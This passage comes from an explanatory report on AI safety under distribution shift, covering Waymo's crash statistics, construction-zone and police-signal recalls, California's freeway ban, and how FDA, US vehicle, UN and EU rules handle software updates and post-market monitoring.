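The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and include crashes that other drivers caused. The intervals here assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, and that the human rate is known exactly. The first interval is the widest because it is based on only three crashes.

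### How Waymo matches human drivers

The human figures come from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage. Waymo limits them to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and to the types of road its cars use, but excludes freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The comparison therefore covers city streets in places with little snow.

Crash rates also differ within a county, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human rate for comparison is $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$. Researchers use the same method, importance weighting, to adapt models to new hospitals, while Waymo uses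 it to adjust its human benchmark. The method cannot yet correct for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Waymo also raises the human injury-crash figure because about 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

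### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also found a large reduction. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

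IIHS president David Harkey nevertheless said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one that volunteers its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. But if every type of crash became half as common, the mix would stay the same, so this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less overall.

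Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations.

Critics can also object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic. Waymo's newer cars seem to explain little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. No comparable mileage data exist for sober, attentive drivers.

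Robotaxis also travel empty between rides, with no occupant to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy in an empty car too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Waymo's answer to the worry about extra traffic is less convincing. It claims that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the effect depends on how many human-driven miles its service replaces. At 18% of the human crash rate, Waymo could drive about 4.6 extra miles for each mile it replaces before injury crashes increased. Even a small number of Waymo miles adds crashes if they replace no human driving.

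### The rule of three

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. How much a zero proves depends on the distance. If crashes happen independently at a rate $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

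| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. The Atlanta result is weaker evidence, because a fleet with exactly the human rate would have had about a 15% chance of no serious-injury crashes there.

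Deaths are rarer still. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, used the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. The distance is $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, and a single fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, but it does not publish fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national average also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is not the right benchmark for city streets.

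The required distance grows quickly if safety must be demonstrated separately for one condition, such as rain. If rain made up 5% of driving, the fleet would have to drive 5.5 billion miles to collect 275 million in rain. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace 5.5 billion miles would take about 27 years.

These calculations assume that the software and the roads stay the same. If Waymo changed its software every month and each version were assessed separately, a version would drive about 17 million miles. Even without a death, the upper limit on its estimated death rate would be 16 times the human rate. Waymo combines all its releases because splitting the data would make the results less precise, and notes that studies of older safety technology often combine several manufacturers. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating the average effect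 of the service so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the next release, as the school bus recall showed.

### Refusing conditions

A company can't drive billions of miles in every condition before it opens a service, but it can limit the conditions in which its cars operate. A fleet that doesn't operate in snow, for example, doesn't need to drive well in it. The permitted conditions make up the operational design domain. If $D$ is this set, the cars' inputs come from $P(x \mid x \in D)$ instead of $P(x)$.

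After a recall over flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. All affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April (NHTSA).

Companies also expand the domain as they grow, and each expansion brings back some of the shift that the limits had prevented. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area for Waymo in the north of the state on 21 November 2025, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August 2026, the CPUC approved an updated passenger safety plan that covered a larger domain and a new vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)).

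Limits work best when the operator can check a condition before the trip. A map shows where the freeways are, and a forecast predicts most storms. Construction zones are harder to check in advance because workers can close a lane overnight and move the cones an hour later, so a rule against entering closed lanes helps only if the car recognises that a lane is closed.

### Construction zones in April and May 2026

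Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). Its record on city streets was an uncertain guide to how the cars would perform on freeways, partly because freeways have a different mix of crashes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

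The mix of crash types can change Waymo's overall crash reduction even if its cars are just as good at avoiding each type. If freeways had no intersection, pedestrian or cyclist crashes, and the other main types kept the same frequencies and reductions as on city streets, human drivers would have 407 injury crashes where Waymo had 133, a reduction of 67% instead of 82%. This calculation leaves out hazards specific to freeways, such as coming upon a closed lane at high speed.

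The first known entries into closed freeway areas happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones separating an open lane from a closed one, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

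According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possible cause resembles the fault with school buses, where a rule for one hazard overrode the correct response to another. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, all of its fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways without a human.

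The 13 entries happened on only three dates, so they weren't independent. When one closure confuses the software, every car that reaches it may make the same mistake. Three independent events are a poor basis for estimating a rate, since the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. (The filing also mentions other events without counting them.)

### The June fix and the autumn entries

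When Waymo first filed the recall on 17 June, the remedy was not ready for the whole fleet. The amended filing of 2 July describes new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave remote agents more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The company began updating cars on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

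The incidents in the November recall therefore all happened after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

The 14 weeks between the return to freeways and the first of these incidents were weak evidence that the fix worked. Before the fix, cars had entered construction zones on three known dates in about six months, or roughly one every nine weeks. At that rate, 14 weeks would pass without such an incident about 21% of the time.

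The fix may have failed, or it may have worked only for the closures that the cars mishandled in spring. A later software release could also have weakened it. The November recall includes sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not, so some of the new incidents may have involved a different system. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by running the new software on recordings from April and May, and the June software on recordings from October and November.

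Two incidents in the Bay Area led California to ban Waymo's cars from state freeways. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 while officers were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

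The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It did so because Waymo's cars had kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets.

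The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had no final software fix when it filed, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. This prevents further entries even if nobody yet understands the cause, but it also stops freeway service in the meantime.

### Police hand signals

On the same day, Waymo recalled the same number of vehicles because its cars did not always stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. It had corrected the software before filing.

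A car should normally go at a green light, but it should wait if an officer is holding up a hand. This is concept shift for software that relies only on the light, but not for software that detects the officer and gives the hand signal priority.

A car could therefore move too early because it doesn't notice the officer, which calls for better perception, or because it notices the officer but misjudges when it has permission to leave. As with the school buses, the danger came from a car that had stopped correctly and then set off again.

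### What should count more when a fleet expands?

Supporters of expansion point to the injuries that human drivers cause. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed an earlier set of Waymo's data covering nearly 100 million miles and argued for wider adoption on public health grounds (eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*). Waymo cites a second RAND study, which modelled two options: deploying cars now that are slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, deploying earlier prevented more harm. On this view, a regulator who reacts to every unusual failure will leave more people in human-driven cars, where more of them will be hurt.

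The results from different cities also support this side. Human drivers' injury crash rates range from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles across the five areas, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's driving on city streets seems to transfer between these areas much better than the planners did in the simulated tests of new cities.

Opponents give more weight to the repeated failures. Teamsters California, a union with a stake in the outcome because its members include truck drivers, is suing the DMV over rules that allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks. Its co-chair Peter Finn argues that the dangers of robotaxis will grow with vehicles up to 16 times heavier that travel at highway speeds (Teamsters (2026)). Waymo's crash record is little help in assessing his claim because it covers neither trucks nor freeways.

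The repeated entries matter because they are evidence about Waymo's process for finding and fixing faults. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April and introduced measures, but more entries occurred in May. It then changed the software, and more occurred in October. The consequences of a shared fault also increase as the fleet grows.

The lack of collisions so far is only modest reassurance. With 11 entries into closed lanes and no crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a crash per entry is 24%. Suppose freeway service prevents one serious-injury crash per 20 million miles, and a car enters a closed lane once per million miles. The service would then do more harm than good if over 5% of entries led to a serious-injury crash. If the risk were 5%, there would still be a 57% chance of no such crash in 11 entries.

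The repeated failures should therefore weigh more than the overall crash rate in judging Waymo's safety on freeways, because that rate comes from other roads. The crash rate is much better evidence about the existing service on city streets, and failures in freeway construction zones are a poor reason to stop that service. California's ban follows this distinction by removing Waymo's cars from freeways but letting them drive elsewhere. Any harm from the ban is harder to estimate, because some passengers will travel the same freeways with human drivers instead, and nobody has published a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash there.

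## Rules for medical devices and automated vehicles that change after approval

When a regulator approves a medical device or an automated vehicle, its evidence comes from one version of the software and one set of test data. Afterwards the maker updates the software, and hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways a year after the company had begun offering rides there, and by then the cars were running different software from when the rides began.

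These two kinds of change can hide each other. Let $R(f,P)$ be the error rate of software version $f$ on cases from distribution $P$, with subscript 0 for the time of approval and 1 for today. The total change in the error rate is then

$$R(f_1,P_1)-R(f_0,P_0)=\underbrace{R(f_1,P_1)-R(f_0,P_1)}_{\text{effect of the update}}+\underbrace{R(f_0,P_1)-R(f_0,P_0)}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

Suppose a device had a 5% error rate at approval. New scanners raise its error rate to 9%, and an update lowers it to 7%. A maker that compares the two versions on current data sees an improvement of 2 percentage points, but patients still face more errors than the regulator accepted. To measure both the scanners' effect and the update's, someone has to keep running the old version on recent cases, as Wong and colleagues did with the first sepsis model.

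The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its medical device framework for products that stay the same (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025, *FDA Oversight*), such as a hip implant (the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Beyond the Algorithm*). By September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, according to Laurent (2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*).

### Predetermined change control plans

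A US maker normally needs a new application before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, it can get permission in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The agency explains what to include in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance that it had first finalised in December 2024. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's 2024 text describes in detail:

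- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will come, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for a reason it can't resolve, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.
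- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect on the device.

The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, four of which are in the table.

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict a patient's instability before it begins |
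| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining at individual sites for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same images |

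Several of the allowed changes address a distribution shift before it happens. For example, the maker of the feeding-tube software can test and add new X-ray machines without waiting for the FDA. But a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The collapsed-lung detector falls outside that use, even though in the FDA's example it is as sensitive and specific as the original function.

The ventilator example shows why the testing method matters as much as the change itself. Changing the reference standard, which is the method for deciding the correct answer, can change a model's score even when the model stays the same, as the different definitions of sepsis did. If makers could choose a new reference standard after approval, a passing score would be weak evidence that the changed model works.

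A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, in which case the FDA approves a procedure for producing models. This suits products such as the second sepsis model, which hospitals tuned on their own records. The quality of the procedure then matters more, because the FDA may not see each hospital's results before staff start using the new version.

### What a passing update proves

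The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a maker compared only successive versions and allowed each to lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%, and each would pass. In the patient monitor example, the margin is measured against the original device, which prevents this gradual decline.

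Proving that a new version stays within a margin takes many cases. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90%, the plan allows a loss of up to 3 points, and the new version is exactly as good as the old one. For an 80% chance of passing, with a 2.5% risk of wrongly passing a version whose sensitivity is only 87%, the maker needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.03^2}\approx 784$$

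patients with the disease. This treats the original sensitivity as known exactly, so the real number would be somewhat higher.

A device can pass overall but fail on one scanner. If a new scanner supplies 10% of the positive test cases, sensitivity could fall to 75% on its images and rise to 91% on the rest. Overall sensitivity would then be 89.4%, well within the margin. The FDA asks makers how their data are distributed across patients, sites and equipment, and whether that matches intended use. Representative data don't remove the problem, because the new scanner's share is small in real use too. The plan would need a separate pass mark for the new scanner and enough cases from it to test the device.

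Reusing the same test data also makes it more likely that a model will pass when it should not. If a maker tests 20 retrained models, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. The FDA therefore asks makers how they will keep test data separate from development and limit what they learn from repeated tests.

A plan permits changes but doesn't require them, and the FDA doesn't count it as a deviation if a maker never carries out a planned update. A company could therefore have permission to retrain its model when the patient population changes, notice such a change, and not retrain it. The plan mainly controls the effect of updates, which is the first term in the equation above. Finding the effect of a shift requires monitoring.

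### Monitoring devices in hospitals

Paragon Health Institute (2025), a health policy think tank, says testing before sale is necessary but not enough, because some failures appear only after the data gradually change or in rare situations. The FDA expects makers with an authorised plan to monitor safety and performance as they release updates, and asks whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. These are recommendations, but the 2022 law lets the agency require makers to notify users or others if a device doesn't work as intended under its plan.

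Recalls provide some evidence of how often devices fail after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recall events between them, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

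That early peak doesn't necessarily mean that devices become safer with age, because devices authorised shortly before the study had no time for later recalls. The figures also don't separate distribution shift from ordinary software faults. A device with no recalls may still have unnoticed errors, because a missed tumour on an X-ray doesn't interrupt anyone's work the way a program crash does.

In 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, replied in the *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association wanted oversight to focus on higher-risk devices and fit existing rules. It also asked the FDA to address the lack of infrastructure and resources, particularly at rural hospitals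 and those that serve many poor patients.

Apart from the financial problem, small hospitals see too few cases to detect a decline in a device's performance quickly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, with a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital needs about 69 confirmed cases of the disease. A hospital that confirms one case a week would need 16 months to collect them. Combining data from several small hospitals would shorten the wait only if the device has the same problem at all of them.

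In its next consultation, in August 2026, the FDA asked for views on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Their output is harder to score than a classifier's answer of "cancer" or "benign", for which hospitals can track sensitivity. A generated paragraph about the same image can be right about the tumour but wrong about its position, so assessors must first decide what counts as an error.

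The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, called for manufacturer accountability, change control plans and federal-state sandboxes, which are schemes for trying products under supervision. In October, the FDA made draft guidance on generative AI one of its priorities for fiscal 2027. It also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

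### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the work in November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure performance over time.

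Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that participating hospitals will form an advisory group, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and the public will get interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028 if the 12 months begin after that.

ECRI separately collects voluntary reports of errors in which an AI tool may have played a part, investigates them, and shares its findings with whoever reported the error. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure quickly. Like the counts of school bus violations, however, they can't show how common the failure is, because they don't include how often the tool was used and hospitals report only errors they notice. A system that follows devices across hospitals can supply the number of uses, but measuring the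 failure rate also requires someone to establish the correct diagnoses.

Hospitals that volunteer may be unrepresentative too. If they have more staff and newer equipment than average, a device could look good on the public dashboard but perform badly in a rural clinic. ECRI could reduce this bias by recruiting small hospitals and publishing separate results for each type of site and scanner.

Detecting a failure helps patients only if somebody can act on it. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide before installation who has authority over a device. Health Data Management distinguishes among the powers to override a single result, suspend the device across a department, and return it to service. Returning a device to service needs particular care, because several of Waymo's failures occurred when a stopped car started moving again.

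### Automated vehicles in the United States

US vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and don't need federal approval before selling them. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no general test of how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate defects after sale and order a recall. States can also require permits for driverless service, which is how California removed Waymo's cars from its freeways.

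Waymo could therefore release its August 2025 prediction software without showing any federal agency how it behaved around school buses. A medical device maker with a change control plan would have had to assess how such a change affected other software functions. Waymo's fault involved this kind of effect, because the new predictor triggered an older rule about blocking buses. But a written assessment would have helped only if an engineer had thought of this interaction or a test had included it.

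The American system also allows quick repairs. Waymo's whole fleet had the school bus fix within three weeks of the decision to release it. If every update had required an application, the cars might have kept driving past school buses for longer, or stayed off the road. A sensible compromise would let makers release a change at once if it only makes the car more cautious, but require more evidence for a change that lets it move in new situations. This distinction is imperfect because a more cautious car can also cause a crash, for example by stopping unexpectedly on a freeway.

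### The UN regulation and unknown hazards

Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The United Nations' regulation on automated driving systems, whose draft text a working party agreed in January 2026, adapts this approach to software that drives. It combines several kinds of evidence:

1. The maker writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain.
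2. The authority audits the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, testing software and responding to incidents.
3. The authority checks the maker's claims with tests on tracks and public roads.
4. After launch, the maker monitors its vehicles and reports safety-relevant events.

The text has a parallel version for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States, but those countries can decide whether to adopt it. A separate UN rule, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. Manufacturers must assess whether an update affects characteristics that the authority approved, and go back to the authority if it does.

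In a safety case, a maker states its assumptions explicitly so that later evidence can contradict them. For example, it might state that the rule for clearing a blocked bus never applies while children are boarding, and cite tests with the current predictor. When engineers replace the predictor, they know that those tests no longer support the claim. The audit matters because an authority can't repeat all of a maker's tests and the next version will come from the same process. Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones would be relevant to the audit.

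Makers often base part of this argument on ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard divides driving situations according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers should make known hazardous situations safe or exclude them, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

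Engineers can't write tests for situations that nobody has imagined, but they can sometimes estimate how common those situations are. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 unusual events, and engineers sort them into types. If 40 of those types occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next event is of a new type at about $40/10{,}000$, or 0.4%. The method treats types seen once as similar in frequency to types the fleet narrowly missed. It assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the estimate doesn't carry over to a new city. The estimate also includes new types that are harmless.

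### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI in medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Mukundan and colleagues summarise the main duties. Articles 9 and 10 cover risk management, testing and data, including assumptions about what the data measure. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

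Some of these duties address distribution shift directly. Article 10 requires data to reflect the geographical and practical setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires appropriate robustness throughout the system's life. It also requires makers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops in which biased outputs become later inputs. The sepsis alerts that altered hospital records created such a loop. Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data after sale, under a written plan.

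The Act has a provision similar to the American change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, a change that the maker specified and had assessed at the start doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. EU medical device law already requires device makers to monitor their products. The Act's duties mostly don't apply to cars, because the EU regulates cars through type approval and is to take the Act's requirements into account in future vehicle rules.

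### What each regime asks about shift

| | Evidence by site or condition | Uncertainty and handover | Monitoring in use | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Data should represent intended patients, sites and equipment | No general duty to estimate uncertainty for each case | The FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance | The FDA can order recalls, and hospitals can stop using a device |
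| US vehicle law | No federal driving test before sale | No general federal requirement | Makers report certain crashes and defects | NHTSA can order recalls, and some states can withdraw permits |
| UN automated driving regulation | A safety case for the operational design domain | The system must recognise when it reaches its limits and respond safely | Makers monitor vehicles and report events | Authorities can withdraw approval |
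| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data must suit the intended setting | Makers state accuracy and known limits, and people must be able to intervene | Makers follow a monitoring plan | Users suspend risky systems, and authorities can order withdrawal |

All four regimes are weakest on uncertainty estimates. The UN regulation comes closest to covering them because it requires a car to notice when it is leaving the conditions it can handle, but this duty concerns the boundary of the domain more than errors inside it. None of the regimes sets a general test of whether a system's uncertainty estimates still identify its errors on shifted data, where most methods failed in the retinal experiments of Band and colleagues. An authority could ask for such a test without prescribing a method. The manufacturer would show, separately for familiar and unfamiliar sites, how much the error rate falls as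 the system hands more cases over to a human.

### Objections from makers, clinicians and researchers

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, has argued that the FDA doesn't need new powers. In 2024, it called the agency's authority "flexible and robust enough" for AI, as MedTech Dive reported. Its *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) states that FDA review already considers data quality, bias and performance in the intended patients, and that oversight continues after sale. The argument is reasonable as a point about legal authority, since the FDA can already require much of what monitoring needs. It is less convincing about practice, because the FDA had to ask in 2025 how to measure real-world performance, and then hired ECRI to help develop a method.

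A second objection is that continuous duties favour large companies. ArentFox Schiff argues that regulation over a product's whole life creates barriers to entry and concentrates the market. If monitoring cost $500,000 a year, a company with 1,000 hospital customers would pay $500 per hospital, while a newcomer with ten would pay $50,000 per hospital. Shared monitoring could reduce this gap, because hospitals and regulators would collect the data once for many products. Exempting small companies would be worse, because a patient's risk doesn't depend on the size of the device's maker.

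Hospitals worry that the work will fall on them. Concentrating on higher-risk devices, as the American Hospital Association suggests, would save effort, but a device's risk can change with its use. For example, software that only reorders a radiologist's queue seems harmless while the queue is short, but if the queue grows to several days, a patient the software puts last may wait too long. Risk categories therefore need review when working conditions change.

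Schabacker also questions how much protection a human reviewer provides. Requiring a clinician to look at every AI-assisted X-ray doesn't establish how often a brief glance catches a serious error. Hospitals could measure this by having a second specialist re-read a sample of the reviewed images without seeing the software's answer. Human approval can itself be the step that fails, as it was when Waymo's remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer.

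Another objection from researchers is that regulators may accept accuracy as a substitute for evidence about a particular use. In Mukundan and colleagues' example of retinal screening, good results on photographs support the claim that a system can detect diabetic retinopathy, but using it to decide referrals in a given clinic requires further evidence. They propose a "validity case" that states each claim, the evidence for it and the uses it permits. If the evidence fails, the institution would have to narrow the use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim, and reconsider decisions that relied on it.

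Makers could object that requiring separate evidence for every clinic would keep useful systems from patients for years, and the calculation of 784 cases for a single margin supports this objection. A regulator could instead approve a system for the conditions already tested and let new clinics start using it with specialists checking every result. Each clinic would collect its own evidence while screening patients, but this requires specialists, whose shortage made the software attractive.
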